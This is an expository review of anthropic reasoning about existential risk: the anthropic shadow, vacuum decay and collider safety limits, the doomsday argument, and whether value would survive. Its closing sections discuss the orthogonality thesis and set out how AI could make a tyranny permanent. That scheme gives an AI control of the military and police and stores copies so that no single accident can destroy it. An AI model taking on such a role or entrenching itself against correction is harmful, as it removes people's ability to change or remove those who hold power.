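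Which side is right makes little difference to the limits. The two sides' limits differ by less than a factor of two under the first account, and by a large amount only if observers arise on a nearly fixed schedule.

### Russian roulette

Crisford found the same cancellation two years before Thomas's paper, using a different example, in *Against Anthropic Shadow* (2022). He imagined a planet where catastrophes never kill anyone, but each one might permanently turn the sky from blue to green. People who still see a blue sky after a million years will, on average, have had fewer catastrophes than the true rate implies. They should still trust their records, because a blue sky is also more likely where catastrophes are rare. Crisford then asked what changes if a green sky means that everyone is dead.

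Jonas Moss, a commenter, replied that people must treat their own existence as given, because they can never observe their own non-existence. Crisford tested this with a thought experiment about two guns. One fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and survives. If survival is no evidence of which gun he picked, he should not care whether he uses the same gun for a second round. A player who plans to keep the same gun has about a 50 per cent chance of surviving both rounds, but one who plans to switch has about a one in 1,000 chance, because he is certain to face the dangerous gun once. Moss accepted the point and withdrew his argument, though he remained uncomfortable with the idea that anyone could have observed non-existence.

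As the guns example shows, treating survival as given leads people to act in ways that get them killed and that any outside observer would bet against. *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Rose, 2024), a forum post that shares its title with Thomas's paper, started a discussion in which Will Howard made a similar attempt to defend the anthropic shadow. In his game, a player draws balls from a jar and dies if one is red. Anyone who lives to make the final choice has seen no red balls, so Howard argued that such players should distrust their evidence. After thinking further and simulating the game, he concluded that ordinary Bayesian updating gives the best strategy.

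Taylor (2023), in *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, applied the reasoning to the Cold War. If its chance of causing extinction was either 99 per cent or 10 per cent, and both were equally plausible beforehand, survivors should favour the lower risk by 90 to 1. The two standard rules for reasoning about one's own existence agree on this. The odds are that high only because one of the two risks is so extreme. Taylor also reports Michael Vassar's observation that most nuclear wars would leave survivors who rebuild. If nuclear war were very likely, most people alive after the invention of nuclear weapons should therefore find one in their history, so survivorship can't hide a danger that usually stops short of extinction.

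### One planet or many

A better argument for the shadow starts from the fact that most planets cannot support life. Living on a habitable planet doesn't show that such planets are common. In the discussion that Rose opened, Scott Alexander asked why the same reasoning shouldn't apply to catastrophes. Another commenter, trammell, replied that learning about our own planet from its history is different from learning about planets in general. The longer Earth goes without a catastrophe, the more likely it is that Earth is safe and not just lucky.

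Ćirković first used the model to argue that people cannot judge from the Earth's past how violent planetary histories usually are. That part of the original claim still holds if planets differ, because observers will mostly live on the gentler ones. He points to Tau Ceti, a nearby star that may have about ten times as many comets and asteroids around it as the Sun does, although it is about twice as old. Any planet like the Earth there has probably suffered far worse bombardment. But estimating the danger on this planet doesn't require knowing the average for all planets.

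Now suppose the rate is the same everywhere and there are enormously many planets. Some will have survivors even if the rate is high, so the fact that somebody has survived is hardly evidence of anything. Crisford found that the shadow returns in this case, but only if the reference class consists solely of observers at the same point in their planet's history. The reference class is the group of observers from which people should regard themselves as a random draw. With a wider class, survival is evidence again and cancels the shadow as before, leaving only a version of the doomsday argument.

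It is hard to say what "the same point" would mean outside a model. It might be 4.5 billion years after the planet formed, 3.7 billion years after life began or 100,000 years after language did. Crisford quotes Bostrom, one of the inventors of the anthropic shadow, who has written elsewhere that anthropic conclusions are scientifically respectable only if they do not depend much on the choice of reference class. The shadow fails that standard because it depends heavily on this choice.

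Lukas Finnveden calculated how much difference other planets make without this special class. In his example, the risk of extinction after the first period is either 50 per cent or 10 per cent, with even odds. Someone who has survived on a lone planet should cut the probability of the higher risk from 50 per cent to about 36 per cent. With two planets, one standard rule still gives 36 per cent and the other gives 38.5 per cent. More planets would widen the gap a little, but Finnveden doesn't think it could become large with ordinary reference classes.

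### A lucky past and a fragile present

*A Pin and a Balloon* (Turchin, 2022) gives another reason to fear the shadow. It argues that if humanity has survived by luck, some catastrophe may be long overdue, and a small push could set it off. Turchin imagines a natural nuclear reactor in the Earth's core that has an even chance of exploding, and killing everyone, in any 100 million years. The Earth would have had only about one chance in 35 trillion of lasting 4.5 billion years. People now would still have an even chance of surviving another 100 million years, which is plenty of time to settle other planets. But sending a probe with its own small reactor down to the core, as a group of Russian scientists once proposed, might set off the explosion.

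Turchin calls this anthropic fragility. It requires a catastrophe that was likely but by chance did not happen, a quantity that builds up towards a threshold, human actions that increase that quantity, and ignorance of where the threshold lies. His main example is global warming. One simulation suggests that a water-covered planet can settle into a hot, humid state with an average temperature of about 57 °C, compared with about 15 °C on Earth today. The Earth has been some 15 °C warmer than it is now without entering this state, so the threshold seems to be at least that far away. Turchin replies that nobody could have observed an Earth that did enter it. He cuts the estimate by a factor of ten and concludes that the threshold might lie between 1.5 and 4.5 °C of warming.

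He gives no good reason for the factor of ten. It resembles his estimate that a lucky past shortens the expected future by a factor of ten to a hundred, but years of future life don't convert into degrees of warming. Studies he cites put the carbon dioxide needed at 3,360 to 30,000 parts per million, while the worst standard scenario reaches about 1,000 by the end of the century. He answers that methane and other feedbacks might make up the difference, and admits that he is describing a small probability of a very bad outcome.

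If Thomas is right, the argument also fails at an earlier step, because survival is strong evidence against an overdue catastrophe. Suppose someone thinks a core is equally likely to explode with a half-life of 100 million years or 10 billion years. After 4.5 billion years without an explosion, they should favour the longer half-life by about 26 trillion to 1. Turchin rejects the related point that observers could have arisen earlier, arguing that people able to understand the problem have existed for only about 50 years. But their recent appearance doesn't show that they couldn't have appeared sooner.

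Even a lucky history need not leave anything fragile. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *A Pin and a Balloon* compares a plane full of holes, which can still fly but may not be able to land, with a tank that is undamaged because every shell happened to miss it. Some good luck also lasts. Turchin cites work by David Waltham, who estimated a chance below one in 100,000 that the solar system would have such slow cycles in the Earth's orbit and tilt, and suggested that only a planet with a stable climate could have produced observers. If so, people still benefit from an unusually steady orbit.

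Tyrrell's simulated planets fall in between, since a planet that stayed habitable in one run was more likely to do so in another, but far from certain to. The simulations covered billions of years, though, so we can infer little from them about the next century.

Turchin's argument is stronger for actions with no precedent. Physicists have defended particle colliders by pointing out that cosmic rays have struck the atmosphere at higher energies for billions of years without harm. Adrian Kent noted that whatever a cosmic ray creates flies on at nearly the speed of light, whereas the products of two colliding beams can be almost at rest relative to the Earth, and so would have longer to do damage. A safe record is evidence only about the conditions that produced it, whether or not there is an anthropic shadow.

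### What remains disputed

No formal rebuttal of Thomas's paper seems to have appeared in 2025 or 2026, but the idea is still in use. *Anthropic Shadow Geopolitics* (akarlin, 2025) applies it to world politics. A commenter objected that this was like believing in a God-given power of the soul that protects civilisation from extinction. Selection can explain why survivors find that their past was lucky, but it does not protect them afterwards.

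The deeper disagreement is over whether people may treat their own existence as evidence. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) argues that a selection effect explains why nobody observes a lifeless world but not why there is any life to do the observing, and acknowledges that this argument depends on rejecting the view that selection settles the matter. The choice of reference class is also unresolved, and *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) still treats it as an obstacle to working out how common life is in the universe. Someone who takes existence as given, or uses the narrow class that Crisford describes, can consistently accept the anthropic shadow, but they would also have to accept the consequences of that choice in other cases, such as indifference between the two guns.

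For many hazards, this question need not be settled, because there is evidence that does not depend on whether humans survived. The Moon has kept its craters for billions of years, and an impact there would have killed no one on Earth. In 1999, Arnon Dar and colleagues similarly defended colliders by arguing that if high-energy collisions could create matter that destroys planets, astronomers would see stars and other bodies collapsing at random. Vacuum decay is harder to check because no one could observe it elsewhere and survive. Tegmark and Bostrom instead looked to the date of Earth's formation for evidence of its rate.

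## What our place in time says about the danger

Two kinds of evidence bear on the rate of vacuum decay, particle theory and the date at which observers find themselves alive.

### How stable empty space is

The Higgs field has settled at a value where its energy is low, but at some much larger value its energy might be lower still. A barrier would separate the two values, and the field would have a small chance of quantum tunnelling through it. If this happened anywhere, a bubble of the lower-energy state would spread from that point, and ordinary matter could not exist inside it.

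Whether a lower-energy state exists depends largely on the mass of the top quark, the heaviest known elementary particle. *Top-Quark Physics after Evidence for Toponium* (2026) explains that under the Standard Model, the established theory of particle physics, empty space is completely stable only if that mass is below about 171.5 GeV. Some measurements are too close to this figure to settle the matter, and another is clearly above it. If empty space is unstable, *Higgs criticality in and beyond the Standard Model* (2024) puts the expected wait before it decays, under the same theory, at about 10⁹⁸³ years, with an uncertainty range of 10⁵⁵³ to 10²³⁹³ years. *Revising the full one-loop gauge prefactor in electroweak vacuum stability* (2024) corrects part of the calculation, which shortens the estimate only slightly.

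These figures assume that the Standard Model holds at energies nearly a million times higher than any collider has reached, and physicists disagree about whether to trust it that far. For *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay*, Stone, Saleh and colleagues (2025) asked 105 specialists how likely it is that empty space can decay, and 20 replied. The average answer was 45.6 per cent. Seven gave 70 to 95 per cent, because the Standard Model predicts that empty space can decay. Another seven gave 10 per cent or less, many of them because they expect undiscovered physics to change the result. The other six chose 50 per cent, often to indicate that nobody can know.

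### Planets that formed early

In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), Tegmark and Bostrom looked for a limit on the danger that does not depend on particle theory. They thought the Earth's survival could not provide one because of the anthropic shadow, meaning that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived.

Astronomers can test for most cosmic hazards by looking at objects whose destruction would not have killed us. The other planets still pull on one another as expected, so none has become a black hole or a ball of exotic matter. Astronomers have also seen planets pass in front of other stars, and have found stars more than 10 billion years old. A chain reaction spreading more slowly than light would show up as dark spheres in the sky. Vacuum decay is the only hazard that these observations can't test for, because the destruction would arrive almost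 together with the light that revealed it.

To limit it, Tegmark and Bostrom asked when observers' planets should have formed. Let f(t) be the rate at which habitable planets form at time t after the Big Bang, and τ the average time before decay strikes a given region. A planet can form only if its region has lasted until then, which has probability e^(−t/τ). The formation dates that observers find should therefore follow

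f(t) × e^(−t/τ)

scaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Observers also need time to evolve, but if evolution takes as long on late planets as on early ones, this multiplies every date by the same factor and drops out.

Suppose τ is a billion years. A region then has about a 1 in 150 chance of lasting 5 billion years and a 1 in 9,000 chance of lasting 9.1 billion. If equal numbers of planets formed at those two times, observers on the earlier ones would be 60 times as common. The Earth formed about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which would be surprisingly late if τ were that short.

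Tegmark and Bostrom used a simulation of planet formation to work out how likely it is that we would find ourselves on a planet that formed as late as Earth, given different values of τ, the average time before vacuum decay destroys a given place. The chance of a date that late or later is 5 per cent if τ is 2.5 billion years, 1 per cent if it is 1.6 billion and 0.1 per cent if it is 1.1 billion. They therefore rule out values of τ below these at 95, 99 and 99.9 per cent confidence respectively. Even if τ were 1.1 billion years, the chance of vacuum decay here would be only about one in 11 million per century. They add that the true limits are probably tighter, because a bubble starting anywhere in the region from which light could have reached us would have destroyed us, and that region has grown over time.

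### Hazards that need a planet to strike

Adrian Kent objected in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that the weighting is wrong for most of the hazards that Tegmark and Bostrom discussed, because hazards such as asteroid impacts can destroy a planet only after it forms. If planets need 4.6 billion years to produce observers, one that formed 5 billion years after the Big Bang and one that formed after 9.1 billion have the same chance of surviving such a hazard for long enough, e^(−4.6/τ). Observers would then be no more likely to live on the older planet, and the Earth's formation date would be no evidence about τ.

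Kent is right about asteroids, exploding stars and hostile robots, but the weighting does apply to vacuum decay, because it can destroy a region before any planet forms there. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent and others for spotting loopholes. They base the timing argument on vacuum decay and use the ages of planets and stars to limit how likely several of the other hazards can be.

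Thomas thinks this indirect argument is unnecessary, because the survival of this region is itself evidence. The likelihood of τ is the chance that the region has lasted from the Big Bang until now, which is e^(−13.7/τ) with τ in billions of years. That chance falls to 5 per cent when τ is about 4.5 billion years, so the limit is nearly twice as strong as the one Tegmark and Bostrom found.

Kent's objection is also weaker on this view, because the Earth's 4.5 billion years of survival are direct evidence about a hazard that strikes only existing planets. The likelihood of surviving that long falls to 5 per cent when τ is 1.5 billion years. Whether or not Thomas is right, natural vacuum decay is a negligible danger on any timescale that people plan for.

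### Cosmic rays and colliders

A limit on how often a disaster happens naturally also limits the chance that people will trigger it by accident, provided the events that might cause it are more common in nature than in experiments. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven, in New York, smashes gold nuclei together. Before it started, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues considered whether it might set off vacuum decay in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. They relied on Piet Hut and Martin Rees's 1983 calculation that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions between cosmic rays had already happened close enough for us to have felt the effects. Experimenters planned about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, so Jaffe and colleagues put the chance of disaster below 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

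Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that this argument also treats the universe's survival as evidence. They reasoned instead that natural catastrophes of this kind happen less than once in a billion years. Brookhaven's report suggested that nature would trigger them at least 1,000 times as often as a collider would, so the risk from colliders is below 10⁻¹² per year.

Kent replied that the factor of 1,000 was not secure. Jaffe and colleagues had themselves noted that it might be only 10 under sufficiently cautious assumptions, which would weaken the limit to 10⁻¹⁰. They thought those assumptions unlikely, but anyone claiming a risk below 10⁻¹² has to show that the probability of the assumptions being correct is far smaller than 10⁻¹². The criticism matters little for vacuum decay, because Hut and Rees counted about 5 × 10³⁵ natural collisions for each one planned at RHIC. It matters more for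 strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert ordinary nuclei into more strangelets until they consumed the Earth.

The evidence about strangelets came partly from the Moon, where iron nuclei from space have struck other iron nuclei about 10²⁸ times without converting the Moon into strange matter. But if dangerous strangelets arise only when gold hits gold, at RHIC's energies and at rest, the Moon's survival is no evidence that the collider is safe. Jaffe and colleagues found these assumptions implausible and relied mainly on theory. A dangerous strangelet would have to be stable, small enough for a collider to make and negatively charged, and they thought each of these unlikely.

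Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, stresses that such figures are upper limits, not estimates of the risk. Arnon Dar and colleagues used the rate of exploding stars to put the chance of a strangelet disaster below 2 × 10⁻⁸ for RHIC's ten planned years, and inferred that it would be safe to run the machine for 500 million years. The same limit would allow one expected destruction of the Earth over that period.

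An argument for safety may also contain a mistake. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) consider a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is one chance in 1,000 that the report is flawed, and one in 1,000 that the catastrophe happens if the report is flawed, the overall risk is about one in a million. They count some 30 steps in the argument of Dar and colleagues, so an error rate of only one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3 per cent chance of a flaw somewhere. They add that RHIC ran for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed the selection effect. If Thomas is right, that omission was never a flaw, but nobody had established this when the collider started.

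Physicists made a stronger case for the safety of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculate that cosmic rays with at least the equivalent energy have hit the Earth more than 3 × 10²² times, which is as many collisions as about 100,000 complete LHC programmes would produce. Across the visible universe, cosmic rays have produced as many collisions as about 10³¹ programmes would. On vacuum decay, the physicists again cite the universe's survival. If Thomas is right, that argument is sound as it stands. Otherwise, it needs something like Tegmark and Bostrom's limit.

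Microscopic black holes were harder to dismiss, because the fast ones made by cosmic rays might pass straight through the Earth while slower ones from a collider stayed. Ellis and colleagues expect any such black hole to evaporate at once. If they did not evaporate, the Earth would also have stopped any electrically charged ones made by cosmic rays. Even uncharged ones would have stopped inside white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are far denser. If they grew fast enough to threaten the Earth, they would have destroyed such stars long ago, but astronomers still see them. No selection effect distorts this evidence, since people would have survived the loss of a distant white dwarf. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) applies the same kind of test to a proposed collider about seven times as powerful.

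Stone and colleagues asked their 20 physicists whether arbitrarily advanced technology could reliably trigger vacuum decay, if decay is possible at all. Eleven said there was no chance, some of them because nature would already have triggered it. Five put the chance at 90 per cent or more, reasoning that a determined civilisation could do anything the laws of physics allow. Deutsch's principle leads to the same conclusion as these five, if physical law permits any way to trigger the decay.

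### The doomsday argument

The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie drew a much gloomier conclusion from a different fact about when we live, our place in the order of human births. Mogensen (2019) gives an example in *Doomsday rings twice*. Suppose that either 100 billion people will ever live, because humanity dies out fairly soon, or 100 trillion will. Someone who has studied the dangers gives the smaller total a 5 per cent chance, then takes into account being roughly the 60 billionth human. The chance of having that exact birth rank is one in 100 billion if the total is 100 billion, and 1,000 times smaller if the total is 100 trillion. The birth rank therefore raises the odds of early extinction by a factor of 1,000, from 19 to 1 against to about 53 to 1 in favour, a probability of 98 per cent.

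The calculation depends on the self-sampling assumption, under which people should reason as if they were randomly drawn from everyone in their reference class. Without it, a birth rank of 60 billion shows only that at least 60 billion people will live, which both hypotheses already imply.

Gott published a related rule in 1993 that needs no starting opinion. If we are observing humanity at a random moment in its history, there is a 95 per cent chance that the moment falls outside the first and last 2.5 per cent. In that case, humanity's future will last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. For a past of 200,000 years, the range is about 5,100 to 7.8 million more years. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) describes a variant that uses birth rank instead of time. Lampton (2019), in *Doomsday*, works out that about 100 billion people have been born so far, so the rule gives 99 per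 cent confidence that fewer than 10 trillion will ever be born. He denies, however, that the argument has any predictive power.

If everyone who ever lives uses Gott's rule to infer that they are not among the first 1 per cent of people, 99 per cent of them will be right. But a rule that works for most people can fail badly for someone who knows more. It gives a woman of 80 an even chance of reaching 160, which is far too high given what we know about how long people live. We know much less about how long civilisations last, but we know something about asteroids, diseases and weapons, and the rule leaves that out.

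### Why you might expect to exist

The best-known reply to Carter and Leslie is the self-indication assumption, which Dennis Dieks suggested in 1992. On this view, a person's existence is evidence that many people exist, because a larger population gives that person more chances to be one of them. *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* (Olum 2002) defends this reply. In Mogensen's example, the assumption first raises the odds in favour of 100 trillion people from 19:1 to 19,000:1. Learning one's birth rank then divides the odds by 1,000, returning them to 19:1. The doomsday argument therefore leaves the chance of early extinction unchanged at 5 per cent.

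One problem for this reply is a case that Bostrom calls the Presumptuous Philosopher. Physicists have ruled out all but two theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. They are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between the theories when a philosopher tells them it is unnecessary, because the theory with more observers is already a trillion times as likely. Almost everyone thinks the philosopher is wrong.

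Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, avoids both assumptions. He has people update on everything they know, including all their memories, but treat it only as evidence that somebody with those memories exists. Knowing that the 60 billionth person exists doesn't change their estimate of the chance of an early end. But *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* argues that this rule is presumptuous too. Under one common choice of starting beliefs, a woman who had spent her whole life in a cell could become 99.9 per cent confident that life arises on more than one suitable planet in 1,000.

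### Other civilisations

The doomsday argument also changes if humanity is one civilisation among many. Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013), in *Universal Doomsday*, suppose that a fraction f of civilisations survive their early dangers and grow to R times the size of the rest. If people are random draws from all civilisations, the chance of living in an early period like ours is

1 / (1 + f(R − 1))

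With R at a million, the chance of finding ourselves early is about one in 500,000 if half of all civilisations survive, and about one in two if only one in a million does. Finding ourselves early is therefore evidence that most civilisations die young, and that ours probably will too.

The effect can be much milder than in the original argument. Someone who starts out thinking every value of f is equally likely gives humanity a 50 per cent chance of long-term survival. They should then lower that estimate to about 7 per cent, compared with one in a million under the original argument.

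But the answer depends heavily on the starting beliefs. Gerig and colleagues compare two people who both expect about three threats and think half of all civilisations survive any given one. Both begin with a chance of survival near 40 per cent (the paper gives about 80, but its formulas give half that). They differ only in how quickly the probability they assign to very large numbers of threats falls as the number grows. One ends with a chance of about 2 per cent and the other with four in a million. Nobody knows enough about other civilisations to choose between these starting beliefs. The three authors also disagree about the self-indication assumption, which would cancel the whole effect.

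Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, claims to have a version of the doomsday argument that the self-indication assumption cannot cancel. Suppose a million balls are divided among an unknown number of urns and numbered from 1 in each. Someone who draws a ball marked 20 should suspect that there are many small urns, since a few huge ones would contain hardly any balls with that number. Simpson argues that, likewise, a preference for a large total number of observers is no reason to expect large civilisations, because the total could equally come from many small ones. He estimates a 13 per cent chance that humanity dies out this century, or roughly 0.2 per cent per year, and an even chance that it lasts another 700 years.

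The result depends on fixing the number of balls and letting the number of urns vary. This assumes that if civilisations grow larger, there are correspondingly fewer of them. It seems more natural to suppose that the number of civilisations depends on how often intelligent life arises, not on how long it then lasts. If so, larger civilisations mean more observers, and the self-indication assumption cancels the argument as before.

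### The most important people in history

Mogensen thinks the original argument fails but a related one succeeds. Carl Sagan and others have called the present a time of perils, when existential risk is high but will become very low if humanity gets through. If they are right, people alive now can affect the future more than almost anyone else ever will. Suppose 10 billion people live through this period. They would make up 10 per cent of all humans if humanity ends soon and the total is 100 billion, but only 0.01 per cent if it survives and the total reaches 100 trillion. A person is therefore 1,000 times as likely to be in this influential group if humanity ends soon, and the same calculation raises a 5 per cent chance of an early end to 98 per cent.

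Mogensen treats the two arguments differently because of what people already know. Anyone can think "I am here now", and knows that this place and time would contain exactly one person whether or not humanity ends soon. Mogensen argues that this knowledge already shifts the odds towards a small population, which cancels the correction from the self-indication assumption. It also implies that one was born before all the people who exist only if humanity survives, so learning one's birth rank does not shift the odds further. But it does not imply that one is important, so he concludes that learning this does shift the odds again.

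The numbers in his example do not seem to support that last step. The same 100 billion people exist under either hypothesis, and 10 billion of them live in the time of perils. Someone who knows only that they are among those 100 billion has a 10 per cent chance of being important whichever hypothesis is true, so learning that they are important gives them no further evidence of an early end.

Mogensen does not insist on the gloomy conclusion. He leans towards accepting the argument and instead becoming much less confident that anybody can influence the long-run future, in which case people alive now are not unusually important.

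### Why the flaw is still disputed

Mogensen reports that very few people who consider the doomsday argument become much more worried about extinction. The argument has obvious weaknesses as a forecast. It limits the number of births rather than the number of years, so a small population with very long lives could last far longer than Simpson's 700 years. It identifies no danger that anyone could study or prevent. Its answer ranges from no change to near-certain doom, depending on principles that no experiment can test.

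It is much harder to say which step of the doomsday argument is wrong. Bostrom blames the choice of reference class. Mogensen replies that every inference from frequencies requires choosing one, so the objection is not specific to this argument. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* treats a change in the size of the class as a change in the question. A forecast for the genus *Homo* starts from a higher birth rank than one for *Homo sapiens* and allows for more future births. Thomas would match beliefs to known chances only after people have learned who they are and when they live, which prevents the shift toward earlier extinction. *Against Self-Location* (2024) goes further and denies that reason requires the self-sampling assumption.

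*The Noonday Argument* (2021) points out that the total number of people that best fits anyone's birth rank is the smallest possible one, which would make that person the last human ever born. The argument starts from the idea that we are not special, yet the hypothesis it favours most puts us at the end of history.

The reasoning also applies to the past. If a disaster killed everyone but one woman, and she knew it, the self-sampling assumption would give her evidence that few people had lived before her. Critics regard this as absurd. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* accepts the inference as correct, but replies that she would have so much other evidence about the past that this inference would hardly change her beliefs.

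## Whether what is valuable would survive with humanity

Humanity could survive for a billion years and still lose most of the value its future could have held. The equations of known physics have no term for value, so nobody can derive a good future from them, just as nobody can derive survival. People who expect the future to go well if humanity avoids extinction usually base that view on history or on the power of reason.

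### Moral progress so far

Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies with some mixture of slavery, cruel punishment and the subjugation of women. Much of this has changed within a few centuries. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* cites a dataset that classes every country before 1849 as an autocracy and 91 countries, just over half, as democracies today. The world is slightly less democratic than it was 20 years ago, but most dictators now pretend to run democracies, which would have seemed bizarre in 1800.

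Anyone who expects this progress to continue needs a mechanism that will sustain it. Education might be one, if people who reason better also notice when they treat others unfairly. Selection might be another, since societies whose members cooperate tend to grow richer, and others then copy them or fall under their influence. Selection may also favour altruists, because people who care about later generations save more and so come to own a larger share of the world.

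The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse find such arguments weak in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), part of the research organisation Forethought's *Better Futures* series. People today got their values from the history they are judging, so they would probably see progress whichever way it had gone. If liberal values spread because industrial economies reward them, the reward may disappear once machines do all the work. Many groups won their rights by striking and protesting, but the 70 billion or more land animals that pass through factory farms each year cannot do this, and future engineers might design digital minds never to complain. The argument about patience is weak because zealots can be just as patient as altruists.

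Wealth may not make people much more generous either, even though people with all the food and housing they can use could still help others. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires, who own about $16 trillion, could draw about $800 billion a year without reducing their capital, but give away about $50 billion, roughly 6 per cent of what they could draw.

### Value that returns elsewhere

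Many people once believed that the universe would make up for any loss of value, a belief Moynihan traces alongside the principle of plenitude. In 1750 the astronomer Thomas Wright suggested that the end of a world might matter no more to its creator than an everyday accident does to us, and that such doomsdays might be as common in the universe as birthdays are on Earth. In 1755 Immanuel Kant wrote that nobody should mourn a lost world as a real loss to nature, which keeps making new ones. Both assumed that other worlds were inhabited.

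A weaker version of the belief is still defensible. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill estimates a more than 50 per cent chance that another species on Earth would rebuild civilisation after human extinction, provided most other mammals survived. If no species did rebuild it, he thinks there is about an even chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe. If both chances are one half, this part of the universe would stay empty in only a quarter of cases.

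These are guesses about whether anyone would be here, not about how well they would live. The older belief also offers no comfort if humanity survives in a bad state, because a lasting tyranny with advanced technology could prevent any successor from taking its place, whereas extinction would leave room for one.

### A future without boredom

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that a future whose goals are not inherited in detail from human morality "will contain almost nothing of worth". He would welcome descendants with alien bodies, pleasures and projects that he could never understand, but he thinks they would exist only if somebody's values favoured them.

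Yudkowsky gives three examples in which leaving out a single value destroys nearly everything valuable. In his main example, a mind has every human value except a dislike of repetition, so it finds the best experience it can and replays it until the end of time. A second mind values the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend, but doesn't care whether it has really done so. A third makes real discoveries but attaches no value to experience, so it fills the universe with machinery that feels nothing. Yudkowsky is unsure whether this third case is possible.

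Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind need not get bored, because trying new things is useful only up to a point. Suppose a mind has 1,000 possible experiences and time for a million, and one try is enough to learn how good each is. It can sample them all in 0.1 per cent of its time, and then does best by its own standards if it repeats its favourite 999,000 times. Humans want novelty for its own sake, beyond what efficient exploration requires, because evolution happened to give their ancestors that desire.

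Some of his readers answered that competition would preserve curiosity, because a mind that stopped learning would lose to rivals that kept learning. This is a fair point about a world with many competing minds and a changing environment, but it doesn't apply if one mind or government has already defeated its rivals. Competition would also reward learning whether or not anyone enjoyed it, so the enjoyment could disappear even if the discoveries continued.

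Yudkowsky's examples show that leaving out just one value can ruin a future, provided something powerful enough remakes the world to fit the remaining values. One person's omissions may do far less harm when many people with different blind spots share power.

### Whether intelligence brings good values

A more direct reason for confidence is that very intelligent beings would work out what is right and then do it. Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that they need not, because almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, meaning a goal pursued for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. One could conceive of a brilliant artificial intelligence that wants only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. He allows some exceptions. A very simple mind may have no room for complicated goals, and an intelligent one that wanted to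 be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

The thesis depends on Bostrom's definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit calls this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but points out that such a man could still be an excellent planner.

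Moral realists believe that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. They can reply that a sufficiently capable reasoner would discover these truths, and that nobody can fully understand them without wanting to act on them. Bostrom answers that the orthogonality thesis could hold even then, because a superb planner might lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral truth, or an agent might have other desires strong enough to override its moral beliefs. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on his later book, stresses that he claims only that someone could build a machine with such overwhelming and stable goals.

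This answer works against the claim that intelligence guarantees goodness, since that claim is false if even one intelligent agent with terrible goals is possible. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the orthogonality thesis by arguing that such agents could physically exist. But the realist can still make the weaker prediction that the general ability that produces mathematics and physics usually produces moral knowledge too, and that minds without it are rare. The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, so it neither refutes this prediction nor supports the opposite one, that most intelligent machines will have bad goals.

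### Why past tyrannies ended

History suggests that a totalitarian world government, one that demands complete obedience from everyone, would not last. The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years. The Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for four and murdered about a quarter of the population. The Soviet Union lasted longer, about seven decades, and the Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948.

80,000 Hours identifies three forces that have brought such governments down. Foreign armies defeated the Nazis, the Khmer Rouge, Mussolini's Italy and Imperial Japan. Rival factions or popular movements can overthrow a government from within. Leaders also die, and their successors may not share their convictions. China began moving towards a market economy under Deng Xiaoping after Mao's death, and the Soviet Union collapsed a few years after Mikhail Gorbachev took power.

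The economist Bryan Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or only by luck. In extracts from his work published by Econlib (2005), he argues that a totalitarian state with freer neighbours has to let its future leaders learn from them, or it will fall behind. But leaders who have seen how people live elsewhere tend to lose faith in the system. A world government would have no neighbours, so it could keep its future leaders ignorant without falling behind. Caplan therefore worries that people might create such a government to prevent other catastrophes and end up with a worse catastrophe.

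Removing the neighbours would not by itself make a tyranny permanent, because a government's chance of surviving, like a species', shrinks over time. If a tyranny has a one in 70 chance of collapsing each year, its chance of lasting 1,000 years is about one in 1.8 million. To have an even chance of lasting that long, its yearly risk would have to be about 20 times lower. To have any chance of lasting forever, it would have to keep reducing that risk fast enough, as a species would.

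### How a tyranny could become permanent

AI might reduce those risks greatly. Surveillance could expose a resistance movement before it grew, and autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers who might refuse to fire. Succession is a dictator's hardest problem, but a machine does not have to die. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s copying his mind into a computer, or training an AI to imitate him, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

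The rulers could also leave a constitution in charge. MacAskill, drawing on work by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes how they might do it:

- They train an AI system to understand the constitution and make enforcing it the system's goal.
- They give the system control of the military and police, which are also machines.
- They store copies in several places, so that no single accident can destroy it.
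- They periodically reload the original version to check whether later versions still follow it.

He compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. The population might not object either. If rulers can choose the preferences of the next generation, digital or biological, they can create people who sincerely love the regime and hardly need watching.

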